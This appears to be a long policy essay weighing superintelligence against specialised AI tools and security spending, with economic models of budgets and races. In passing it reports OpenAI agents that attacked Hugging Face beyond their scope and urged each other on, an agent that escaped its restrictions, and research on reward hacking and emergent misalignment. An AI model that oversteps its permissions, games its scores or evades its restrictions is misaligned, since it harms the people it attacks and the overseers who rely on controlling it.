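The benefits and dangers of ASI matter less to the government with a year of computing time if nobody can build ASI for decades. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers estimated the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined estimate moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 at the end of 2024.

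The survey's forecast for when AI could automate every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than its forecast for every task. The researchers don't know why it is later, since a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this kind of framing effect as a weakness of expert surveys, along with the chance that those who reply are unusually optimistic about the field. Such a large gap between the answers to two similar questions suggests that many respondents don't hold a firm view about the date.

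Some experts now expect ASI very soon. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, November 2026) reports that it might arrive as early as 2027 because AI is speeding up AI research.

Many researchers doubt that today's methods can produce superintelligence. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told AFP in 2025 that larger language models alone would not lead to human-level AI. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, reported by Fortune (2025), over three-quarters of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before the models of 2026 existed, so their doubts may have weakened since. But in October 2026, 69.6% of the Cybernews respondents still believed ASI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

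Their answer doesn't necessarily mean a long wait for ASI. In the same group, 26.2% thought AI could already improve itself with little human help, and a system that can do research might find the missing idea. If the sceptics are right, a year on the government's data centre would produce a better general model but not ASI. That model could still help scientists and defenders, but the government would have no reason to expect it to extend lives to 1,400 years.

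## The case for specialised tools in place of superintelligence, and where it is weak

Building ASI would be a poor gamble if safer systems could provide most of the same benefits. Four arguments favour specialised tools or ordinary defences over a race to superintelligence. Their supporters disagree about how close ASI is and whether it would be dangerous. Most of these arguments assume that tools will stay tools, which people have disputed since 2012.

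### The tool AI debate

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a critique of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute warned that a very capable AI would pursue its goal relentlessly, so a small mistake in the goal could be disastrous. Karnofsky replied that the institute had neglected a safer design, a tool like Google Maps, which finds and displays the best route but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it.

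In his account, an agent and a tool both first calculate which action scores best on some measure. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows the user the action, its likely effects and some alternatives.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, answered a month later in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. People cannot check a plan far beyond their own understanding, whereas a driver can judge a route by looking at it. The tool also has to choose which of a huge number of plans to show them. Suppose a hospital uses a tool to choose 40 on-or-off settings for its network. The tool scores about 1.1 trillion combinations and shows the best three. If the score ignores the connections to patient monitors, all three plans may cut the monitors off. Somebody still has to specify what counts as a good outcome, which was most of the problem that worried Yudkowsky.

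Karnofsky's distinction works well where users can check the tool's output, as maintainers can when they read and test a patch. It gives less protection as the tool becomes better at the job than the person reviewing its work.

### Aguirre's case for tools

Anthony Aguirre would rule out AI that combines high generality, capability and autonomy, and build almost everything else. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that people would lose surprisingly little. Many of the most capable systems, such as those that recognise speech or predict scientific results, are already narrow. The world also has plenty of physicists and biologists, so he would give them better instruments instead of replacing them.

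He quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thought that models the size of GPT-4 could power 20 or 30 years of economic growth if developers kept refining them. He also cites modelling by Anton Korinek and collaborators, in which automating parts of jobs raises both productivity and wages up to a point. Beyond that point, AI replaces people entirely, and wages collapse while productivity keeps rising. On this view, workers do better if automation stops short of AGI.

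Aguirre would let a tool act alone only if its developer could state the probability of failure and justify the estimate, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. That probability has to be very small for a heavily used system. If an agent exceeds its limits once in a million actions, a bank whose agents take ten million actions a day should expect ten such failures a day. Mathematical proof could offer better guarantees. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, such as that a person can shut them down, and Aguirre hopes that AI will help extend this to much longer programs and to AI itself.

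He also proposes that governments with computing power to spare pursue an "Apollo project" for secure and controllable systems instead of a "Manhattan project" for AGI. Part of the Apollo project would use AI to rewrite existing software so that people can verify its security. If this worked, maintainers would have far fewer flaws to patch.

The main drawback of relying on specialised tools is delay. Aguirre admits that curing all diseases would take longer without AGI, and he calls this a real drawback. He answers that humanity can wait until ASI is safe, because almost everyone will still benefit then, whereas a fatal mistake would be permanent.

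"Almost everyone" is fair if the delay is short. At the present rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay, or between 7% and 8% of the world's population. But if people alive today have an average of 40 years left, as Nick Bostrom assumes, a 40-year delay would be too late for roughly half of them. The strength of Aguirre's argument therefore depends on how much medical progress specialised tools could bring in the meantime, which nobody knows.

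### The Statement on Superintelligence

Aguirre is executive director of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that launched the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and controllably.

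The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), presents the Statement as support for controllable tools in health, energy and education. The institute's website showed 134,015 signatures by mid-2026. The coalition's breadth is politically impressive, but most signatures are not evidence about whether ASI would be dangerous, since anyone could sign.

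FLI also released a poll of Americans in which 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, while 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5%, which would include people who wanted only light regulation or had no opinion. The 64% figure is better evidence of support for the Statement, although it comes from a campaigning organisation.

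The signatories do not all describe the proposal the same way. Russell says it is not a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The definition of what to prohibit also varies. The announcement defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the Statement's own definition, as quoted in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, requires it to do so significantly at "essentially all" of them. Only the first definition would prohibit a model that outperformed everyone at 60% of cognitive tasks.

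The same blog post reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the Statement counterproductive and silly. He said that any version specific enough to put into practice "would not feel nice to sign". A working ban would have to define which training runs were illegal before anyone knew what the resulting models could do, and inspectors would need access to private data centres. People who agree with the one-sentence Statement might disagree about those powers.

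Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have since introduced a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia distorsionada* (2026). In *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), another coalition objects to a "race to replace" people at work and in their relationships. That objection would apply even to a superintelligence that everyone agreed was safe.

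### Acemoglu's distorted intelligence

Acemoglu signed the Statement, but his argument does not depend on ASI being close. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, distributed by Project Syndicate in autumn 2026), he says he sees no compelling evidence that better-trained and better-monitored models would escape human control. He thinks the problem is how laboratories train their models.

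Acemoglu shares the common worry that a model rewarded for high scores may learn to cheat. He also argues that training a model for one task may distort its behaviour in others. Laboratories use these rewards to improve the same model at coding, legal work and mathematics, and each round of training adjusts the whole model's parameters. He compares the problem to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its test instead of the underlying skill. He says the result would be a "brittle house of cards" that becomes more likely to fail as laboratories demand more of it.

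His remedy is to train and use AI for narrow tasks, each with a carefully chosen measure of success. A model that does only legal work may write bad contracts if it learns to game its legal score, but it should not cause problems outside legal work.

Acemoglu calls the distortion theory a suspicion and says the models are too complex and opaque for anyone to be sure. The Hugging Face attack fits the theory, since OpenAI's agents wrote that the attack was outside their scope but also wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anthropic similarly blamed its own security breaches on recklessness in the narrow pursuit of a task. But these cases could have a simpler explanation, since an agent with a badly designed score might cheat even if nobody had trained it on anything else.

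An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could train one copy of a model on coding, law and mathematics in turn, and three other copies on one subject each, with the same amount of training for every copy. They could then give all four an unfamiliar task where cheating was possible. If the copy trained on three subjects cheated most, that would support Acemoglu's theory of accumulating distortion.

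There is some evidence that training a model on one subject can change its behaviour on others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning users, and the model then gave hostile answers to some questions unrelated to code. This supports the first half of Acemoglu's argument but weakens his remedy, because training a general model for a narrow task may still leave it with faults outside that task.

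The remedy also depends on what sort of specialisation Acemoglu means. A model trained from scratch on one subject would avoid the problem, but he thinks it more realistic to build domain-specific applications that use only some of a general model's abilities. If these applications run on the same model, they share its distortions, and only their tools and permissions limit the damage. A laboratory could instead train a separate copy for each job, so that training on a new legal score affected only the legal copy. This would cost more, and every copy would start with any faults in the original.

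### Gans's reply

The economist Joshua Gans replied to Acemoglu on social media in early October. Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, argues that these are cases of "super AND distorted intelligence". A system can be extremely capable and still pursue the wrong measure. In Bostrom's thought experiment, an ASI told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. If Gans is right, distortion is not evidence that superintelligence is far away.

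Gans also rejects what he calls "walls on use", which would confine AI to safe domains. He thinks they would discourage experiments and leave discovery to a few people. Most of the ways people use AI today would never have appeared, in his view, because nobody would have approved them in advance. He would rather deal with harm after it happens, as societies do with the distortions of human beings. (He acknowledges a bias, since a cautious regulator would probably have blocked his own AI start-up.)

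This argument is persuasive for errors that people can notice and correct, such as a bad contract or a chatbot that flatters its users. It is less persuasive for hacking agents, because a thousand copies of a model can all become reckless in the same circumstances, whereas a company with a thousand employees may have only one who is reckless. At Hugging Face, the agents treated one another's misconduct as a reason to continue. The argument also doesn't apply to extinction, which a society cannot correct afterwards.

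The two economists disagree less than they first appear to, because the right policy could differ by domain. Strict limits are most valuable where mistakes are hard to reverse, so a bank might let staff experiment freely with a model that summarises documents but tightly restrict one that can move money.

### Whether AGI is a useful goal for research

AGI may be a bad research goal, whatever its dangers. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025), a position paper at a leading machine-learning conference, argues that the goal is too vague to guide research and draws resources away from better-defined aims. Its 16 contributors include researchers from universities, Google and Hugging Face.

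They describe six "traps", several of which affect security research. One is an illusion of consensus, since people who all say they are working towards AGI may want different things. Another is a "goal lottery", in which a goal gains favour through money or luck despite lacking scientific or social merit. For example, researchers chase top scores on popular tests because these bring attention, even if the scores poorly predict how a system performs in use.

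"Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research" also warns of "generality debt", which builds up when developers rely on a system's flexibility to avoid deciding what it is for. Engineers usually test a product under its normal operating conditions, but a product that supposedly works anywhere has no normal conditions. A fraud detector does have them, so a bank can measure its errors on last month's payments. A government could aim to cut losses from romance scams by a fifth without increasing the number of honest customers blocked, and it would know in a year whether it had failed. Progress towards AGI can't be tested this way while people disagree about what AGI is.

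Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want AI researchers to pursue many specific goals, to spread computing power more evenly among them, and to involve more disciplines and the people AI affects. They point out that deep learning, the basis of today's models, spent decades out of favour, so a field that concentrates on one approach can neglect the next good one.

They respond to the view that AGI remains a good goal and only needs a better definition. The "Levels of AGI" framework, for instance, separates some of the disagreements about goals and risks, much as published levels of driving automation do for cars. They concede that such efforts might avoid the traps, but reply that people usually adopt AGI as a goal because they want one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They add that the term has so much cultural baggage that even a careful definition could feed the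 hype.

A more serious problem is that pursuing vague goals sometimes produces specific benefits. Anthropic says, for instance, that Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws came from general training. A funder that supported only well-defined security projects might have missed this. The paper's fallback goal, to support and benefit human beings, is at least as vague as AGI, although there are established ways to measure whether a product meets people's needs. The paper's case for spreading resources across several approaches is therefore stronger than its case for dropping AGI altogether.

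### Resilience and AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think both sides pay too much attention to superintelligence. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. A laboratory can develop a new method quickly, but companies then need time to build products with it, and people need time to change how they work. Their newsletter of the same name describes AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence".

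They recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. They reject policies that make sense only if ASI is close, such as restricting powerful models to a few companies. If ASI is not close, these restrictions concentrate power, reduce competition and leave everyone dependent on a few suppliers. Better software maintenance and faster incident reporting would help whether or not ASI is close.

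Narayanan and Kapoor prefer defences outside the model, and phishing shows why. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from phishing, so it can do little to prevent the crime. An email filter or a bank can do more because it has access to other evidence. By this reasoning, much specialised security AI helps build resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor would build it without first settling when ASI will arrive, and they see less need than Aguirre for prohibitions.

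Organisations install security patches slowly, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption. But adoption is slow partly because careful organisations test new software first, and criminals can skip that step. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers used stayed flat in the first half of 2026, which also favours Narayanan and Kapoor's view, though the strongest hacking models were still new.

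Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience approach is weakest if a fast and severe scenario has even a small chance of happening. Suppose AI has a 95% chance of developing slowly and doing 1 unit of harm, and a 5% chance of developing quickly and doing 100 units. Expected harm is 5.95 units. If resilience prevents 80% of the harm in the slow case but only 10% in the fast one, it prevents 1.26 units, or about 21% of the total. Most of the remaining expected harm comes from the fast case. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can justify the 5%, and they are right that such estimates are weak. That makes it hard to know how much protection beyond resilience is worthwhile, but it does not rule out the fast case.

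### Users can turn tools into agents

The main objection to tool AI is that agents will beat tools in the market because they act faster and learn better. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen developed it in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016).

If a security tool detects a stolen login in one second but an analyst takes ten minutes to approve a block, the intruder has just over ten minutes to work. A competing product that blocks the login automatically cuts that to one second. A company that has just lost its customer records will probably buy the competing product, even if it sometimes locks out an honest employee.

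Agents also have an advantage in learning because they can choose what to find out next. A model that only reads code has to guess whether the code contains a flaw, but an agent can run the program, see whether its guess was right and try something else. The systems that find software flaws already work this way, and they would be much worse at defence without these abilities.

Aguirre accepts part of this objection and suggests training systems with limited ability to plan, or "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Both would be less useful to some customers, so a developer who added the restrictions could lose business to one who did not.

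Acemoglu, who wants more AI that helps workers instead of replacing them, has described a related problem in the labour market. According to ETV Bharat's *AI Discussion Should Focus On 'Pro-worker' Systems To Avoid Widening Inequality* (2026), he thinks businesses plan for automation because they expect technology companies to offer nothing else, while those companies build automation because they expect businesses to want it. Tools that help workers might find buyers if somebody made them first. Public funding could help with that, but a product that acts alone would still be faster.

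A tool can also become an agent gradually. A bank might first ask analysts to approve every recommendation, then let the software handle payments under £50, and later raise the limit to £500 because the software has made few mistakes. Each decision could be sensible, but after several years the bank may have few analysts left who can recognise a bad recommendation.

Gwern's argument does not show that every tool will become an agent. Speed matters little when a bank decides whether to close somebody's account, and a bank that has to pay for wrongful closures has a reason to keep a person in charge. Laws can change the incentives by making companies liable for what their agents do. Such laws will be least effective where delay does the most harm, which includes much of cyber defence.

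### Narrow services can combine into a general system

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, offered a more hopeful alternative to a single superintelligent agent. He proposed that AI could develop as a large collection of services, each with a limited task. One service might design circuits and another translate documents. Developing new services would itself be a service, so the collection could eventually do almost any job without containing an agent with goals of its own.

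Aguirre cites Drexler's model with approval. He imagines combining AI components with ordinary software in ways that people can monitor, so that only the whole system is both highly general and highly capable. People would have to control the connections between the components as well as the components themselves.

This condition is hard to meet. If a company has 100 services and lets users run any five in sequence, with repeats, there are ten billion possible sequences, so testing each service separately covers very little of what the system can do. One service could list a company's computers, another could find a flaw in them, and others could write an exploit, send a convincing email and transfer money. Security staff and accountants have legitimate uses for all five, but someone could commit theft with a short program that connects them.

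Drexler's design still has advantages over one large agent. Each service can have a fixed budget and a task with a definite end, and people can inspect what passes between services. The design also separates general ability from autonomy, but only as long as nobody adds a controller that sets goals and calls the services by itself. Based on Gwern's argument, somebody would probably want to add such a controller.

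### A narrow system can be dangerous

A superhuman hacking tool, such as the "cybersecurity superintelligence" that some researchers propose, could shut down a country's hospitals. Restricting AI to a narrow domain, as Acemoglu suggests, does little to prevent this, because it limits harm only if the domain is fairly harmless. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were already working on a hacking test with a narrow score, and a narrower task would not have stopped them, though tighter permissions might have.

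An obedient tool can also be more dangerous than a team of experts. Aguirre observes that a criminal who wants a chemical weapon today has to find chemists, pay them and persuade them to do something plainly illegal. A powerful tool could supply the same knowledge and do whatever it was told. He thinks improved versions of current safeguards might be enough if developers control access to a model, but users can remove the safeguards from a model they can download. He therefore wants strong limits on which models developers may release for download, like the limits on sharing details of nuclear technology.

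Those limits would give more power to the companies and governments that kept access. Aguirre recognises this conflict and proposes publicly owned AI, non-profit developers and AI assistants with a legal duty to serve their users. He also expects any level of AI capability to spread eventually because it is software. He gives a "clear...maybe" to the question of whether people can manage powerful tools.

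### Other countries may still build ASI

A government that builds only tools does not stop its rivals from building superintelligence. Max Tegmark and Dean Ball debated whether to prohibit the technology, including the risks of a unilateral ban, in *Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

Aguirre thinks restraint is in a country's own interest. He describes a race between the United States and China as a contest over which nation superintelligence "gets first", because he thinks neither could control it. He also thinks an American crash programme would encourage China to start one and make an agreement harder to reach. But if the first country to build superintelligence could control it, that country might gain lasting power over a rival that held back.

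The choice therefore depends on the chance of control. Suppose a government sees a 30% chance that its own companies build ASI within ten years and a 20% chance that a rival does so first. If it holds back, the rival's chance rises to 40%, so the total falls from 50% to 40%. Let q be the probability that the builder can control ASI, D the harm if nobody can, and R the harm to this government if the rival can. Holding back is better when

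0.1 × (1 − q) × D > 0.2 × q × R.

If D is ten times R, the government should hold back unless q is above 83%. If D is only twice R, the threshold is 50%. Both thresholds would be lower if the calculation included what the government might gain from its own ASI, and higher if the government's holding back led the rival to slow down too.

Besides restraint, Aguirre wants caps on the computing power used for AI, with security mechanisms built into the chips so that governments can enforce them. These measures could hold back a rival only while training ASI takes more chips than a country can hide.

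## How far money, computing power and people can be moved between the two

If a government holds back from building superintelligence, whether it gets better fraud detection or safer software depends on what happens to the chips, staff and money it withholds. Some of these could move to security work within a week, but others would never have gone to security.

### What the world spends on each

The research consultancy Gartner (2026) forecast in May that the world would spend about $2.6 trillion on AI in 2026. Its table has a line for cybersecurity but none for fraud detection or frontier research. These are the most relevant lines, in billions of dollars.

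| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cybersecurity | 25.9 | 51.3 | 86.0 |
| AI models | 15.5 | 32.6 | 59.2 |
| AI infrastructure | 975.6 | 1,431.5 | 1,890.3 |
| All AI spending | 1,764.9 | 2,595.7 | 3,493.4 |

A consultancy estimates that cybersecurity accounts for 2% of the total in 2026, with 57% more spending than AI models and one twenty-eighth as much as infrastructure. Neither comparison is fair, because the models figure probably covers what customers pay for models rather than what it costs to build them. Chips and data centres belong under infrastructure, but that infrastructure also runs fraud detectors and film recommendations.

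The categories also overlap because money passes between them. When a bank buys a security product built on Claude, the supplier pays Anthropic for the model, and Anthropic spends part of that on research. If 30% of the price goes to Anthropic, an extra £1 of security spending takes at most 70p from general AI. Protecting AI systems themselves is a separate market, which Gartner (2026) expects to reach almost $4.8 billion in 2027.

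Most security spending still has little to do with AI. Gartner (2025) expected organisations to spend $240 billion on information security in 2026, and has since raised that forecast to $247.5 billion, according to Software Strategies Blog. If all AI cybersecurity spending falls within that total, it makes up about a fifth.

Company accounts are firmer evidence, but each covers only one laboratory. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı*, a Turkish news report, says Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs rose 329% to $14.4 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* says they rose *by* $14.4 billion, which would make the total about $18.8 billion. On the lower figure, the $29.5 million in prizes for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge would have covered less than 14 hours of those costs. Much of Anthropic's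 computing serves customers, some of whom use it to look for software flaws.

Mint also reports that Anthropic has promised to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That is 17 times Gartner's figure for one year's spending on AI cybersecurity, though Anthropic will presumably spread the payments over many years.

### Chips, people and public money

Chips are easy to switch between the two. The machines that train a general model can also scan code, so a government with its own data centre could reassign them in days. A company has less freedom because it must serve customers and honour contracts.

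Extra chips may achieve little if something else limits security work. Anthropic's search for flaws in the OpenBSD operating system cost nearly $20,000. The company spends about $53 million a day on computing, enough to pay for some 2,600 such searches. But open-source maintainers already have a long backlog of unpatched flaws, so thousands more reports would help them little. Using the chips to write and test patches would help more.

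Engineers can move almost as quickly. In late November, Anthropic said it was moving more than 100 employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it had already moved dozens, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. The company also said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

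The example shows that people who build general models can do security work, but Anthropic moved its staff to protect its own models and systems. Such people could probably also build better harnesses for finding flaws in other people's code. They would be poor substitutes for a maintainer who has looked after one program for fifteen years, or for an investigator who knows how criminals recruit people to receive stolen money.

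Public grants are the easiest money to redirect, since a research agency can change the subject of its next competition. The sums are small by the standards of frontier AI. If a software maintainer costs $100,000 a year, $10 million would pay for 100 of them for a year, or for under five hours of Anthropic's computing. A funder choosing between those two uses faces a real trade-off, but security would gain much more from the money than a frontier laboratory would lose without it.

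### Private capital and bank records

Private capital is different because investors want a return. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post on the blog thezvi, interprets the company's prospectus to mean that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. If superintelligence were banned, people who bought the shares for that reason would look for the next best return, perhaps in another part of AI or in property, rather than fund romance-scam detection.

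Some private money is already moving towards specialised AI. Gartner (2026) expects spending on domain-specific and specialised models to grow 210% in 2026, as companies pay closer attention to cost, speed and reliability. This growth rate covers every domain, so it does not show how much of the money will go to security.

A bank can hardly move its confidential records from one programme to the other. More computing power can't give a fraud team data that another bank isn't allowed to share. A change in the law or a secure shared facility might help, and neither would take many resources from general AI research. The records wouldn't be much use for building superintelligence either. A bank therefore has almost no choice to make between the two programmes, except when it decides which products to buy.

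### A rule for dividing a budget

For resources that can move, a simple rule shows when moving them is worthwhile. Suppose a government spends a share s of its budget on security and the rest on general research. Let k be the fraction of general research that spills over into security, so that £1 of general research helps defenders as much as k pounds of security research would. Security then benefits from the equivalent of

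s + k(1 − s)

of the budget. Moving £1 from general research to security adds £1 directly but loses the spillover, a net gain of 1 − k. If v is the value of the last pound of security work, b the other benefits of the last pound of general research and r its risk, the government should move the money when

(1 − k)v > b − r.

To avoid counting anything twice, b leaves out benefits to security and r leaves out help to cyber attackers, because k already includes both. If general research helps attackers more than defenders, k is negative.

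Suppose v is £3, b is £6 and r is £4, so general research is worth £2 after subtracting its risk. The last column of the table instead assumes that v starts at £5 for the first pound of security work and falls steadily to zero as security work approaches the equivalent of the whole budget.

| Spillover (k) | Gain to security from moving £1 | Worth moving? | Best share for security |
|---|---|---|---|
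| 0.9 | £0.30 | No | 0% |
| 0.5 | £1.50 | No | 0% |
| 0.1 | £2.70 | Yes | 51% |
| −0.5 | £4.50 | Yes | 82% |

When k is near 1, general research already achieves most of what security research would, so a separate security budget adds little. When k is near 0, the two programmes compete for the same money. When k is negative, moving money from general research to security both funds defence and removes some of the help that general research gives attackers.

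A large enough risk can still reverse the answer when k is high. If r were £5.80 instead of £4, general research would be worth only 20p after subtracting the risk, and moving money would be worthwhile even at k = 0.9. k could also exceed 1 if general research improves defence more than research aimed at defence does. Anthropic's account of how Claude Mythos Preview learned to find flaws makes this conceivable for that one skill.

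The value of k varies too much across security work for a single figure to be useful. Scoring payments for fraud needs little from frontier research, so its k is probably near 0. Paying people to review and install patches also has a low k, until models write patches that need no review. Finding subtle flaws has a much higher k, but each new model gives attackers the same skill, so the net figure could be negative until defenders have repaired the flaws it finds. The best candidates for extra money are therefore fraud data and repairing flaws. The case for moving money from general research into finding more flaws is weaker.

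Nobody has measured k. A funder who thinks it is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5 can use the average, 0, because the first rule is linear in k. The expected gain from moving £1 is then £3, so the funder should move the money. Uncertainty about k isn't by itself a reason to leave a budget unchanged.

A ban is not the same as a transfer. If a government stops a company from spending £1 on general research and only a fraction m of it goes to security instead, the ban is worthwhile when

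(m − k)v > b − r,

ignoring whatever the rest of the money does. With m at 5% and k at 0.1, security ends up slightly worse off, since the lost spillover is larger than the money it receives. The ban then makes sense only if the risk of general research exceeds its benefit by more than 15p in the pound. People who want to prohibit ASI have to defend the ban on grounds of risk. They can't count the hundreds of billions it would block as money for cyber defence.

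### Speeding up defence first

Nick Bostrom suggested in 2002 that people try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He called this differential technological development. He argued that society can influence the order in which inventions arrive even if it can't prevent any of them.

Suppose attackers will get a dangerous hacking tool in five years and defenders will be ready for it in seven. Making all technology arrive two years sooner would leave the two-year gap, but bringing the defence forward by one year and delaying the tool by one year would close it.

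Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea into a principle for funders and governments in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguish technologies that make a risky technology safer, those that defend against its effects, and those that replace it with something less risky. In AI, a monitor that catches a misbehaving agent is a safety technology, and automatic patching is a defensive one. A payments model that does a bank's work without a general-purpose agent is a substitute, the category that specialised AI fits most naturally.

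Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a similar programme in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it d/acc, for defensive (or decentralised, or differential) acceleration. It covers physical protection, protection from disease, computer security, and tools that help people judge what to believe. Buterin worries about both catastrophe and concentrated power, so he prefers defences that people can use without trusting a central authority. By that standard, software that anyone can verify is better than a security service that one laboratory controls.

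Buterin does not think defence would always be enough. In a follow-up in January 2025, he discussed legal liability for AI and, if that proved too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Such a cut would disrupt large security systems, but would barely affect a fraud detector made of decision trees, which needs little computing power.

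One objection to all these proposals is that nobody can predict what research will lead to. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. It now underlies both frontier models and Stripe's payments model, so a committee sorting research into "protective" and "dangerous" in 2017 would have had little idea where to put it. This objection is strong for basic research but much weaker for work close to use, such as patching a hospital's computers, which predictably makes them harder to break into.

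Dual use is a harder problem, because a program that finds flaws for defenders also finds them for attackers. Funders can reduce the problem by choosing work that mainly produces repairs, such as rewriting old code in languages that prevent memory errors. They can't avoid it entirely, because attackers can also learn from published patches.

Better defence could also make people less careful. If it halved the harm from each risky release but companies responded by releasing twice as many, the total harm would stay the same. Differential development therefore works best when something also limits the risky technology, which makes the behaviour of rivals relevant.

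### When a rival takes up the work

Even a laboratory that fears disaster may keep going if it expects a rival to build AGI anyway. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows why with a model of two competitors. The first to deploy AGI becomes the leader and the other the follower. Deployment costs the leader I. With probability p the system is safe and creates value W, of which the follower gets a share f. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are

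leader: (1 − f)pW − (1 − p)D − I

follower: fpW − (1 − p)D.

The catastrophe appears in both lines because it harms the follower just as much as the leader. It cancels out when a competitor compares the two, so leading is better whenever

W > I / ((1 − 2f)p).

This condition does not include D, so a larger catastrophe does not discourage a competitor from going first. However, deployment is worth more than nothing to the leader only if W exceeds (I + (1 − p)D) / ((1 − f)p), which rises with D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where each competitor deploys AGI despite expecting a loss.

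If I = 10, D = 1,000, p = 0.8 and the follower gets none of AGI's value, competitors will race when AGI is worth more than 12.5, but deploying it has a positive expected payoff only above 262.5. If AGI is worth 100, the leader expects to lose 130 and the follower 200, so each would rather lead. Doubling D raises the threshold for deployment to 512.5 but leaves the threshold for racing at 12.5.

The race gets worse when a laboratory believes its own system is safer than its rival's. Both laboratories can believe this, although at least one must be wrong. If a laboratory thinks its system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, going first seems to cut the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Tan calls this perceived benefit the "saviour premium", and in this example it adds another 100 to the advantage of leading.

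Giving the follower a larger share of the benefits would reduce the pressure to race. If the follower received 40%, competitors would race only when AGI was worth more than 62.5, and with equal shares they would have no reason to go first. Making only the leader legally liable would also help, because that liability does not cancel out, although nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

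The model's main weakness is that it assumes that a race is already under way. In the example, both competitors would be better off if they both waited, because neither would lose anything, but the calculation compares only leading and following. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the competitors choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first.

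Tan also expects smaller disasters to have no deterrent effect. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped its restrictions. A company in the purest version of this race would not have paused, but neither OpenAI nor its rivals left the race.

The same reasoning changes the allocation rule in a way that favours security spending. Suppose a government moves £1 from general research to security, and a rival responds with an extra c pounds of general research that is just as useful and just as risky. The move is then worthwhile when

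v − (1 − c)kv > (1 − c)(b − r).

Suppose v is £3, k is 0.5 and b − r is £2. If nobody replaces the lost research, the government gains £1.50 and loses £2 by moving the money, so it should not move it. If a rival replaces half of the research, the government gains £2.25 and loses £1, so it should. For a public funder with no share in the profits, "somebody else will build it anyway" is therefore a reason to put money into defence, although people often use it to defend frontier research.

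Restraint alone may do little to make the world safer if a rival takes up the research that was stopped. If general research does £1 more harm than good and a rival replaces 80% of it, stopping avoids only 20p of harm. If the rival is more careless, stopping may even increase the harm.

### Amodei's proposals for a slower pace

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development, and on 30 November he set out possible legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. But he wants them to slow down enough to do so.

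Amodei's outline includes risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and limits on how fast the most advanced AI can progress. The limits on self-improvement would require a company to wait before using a new model to build its successor. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

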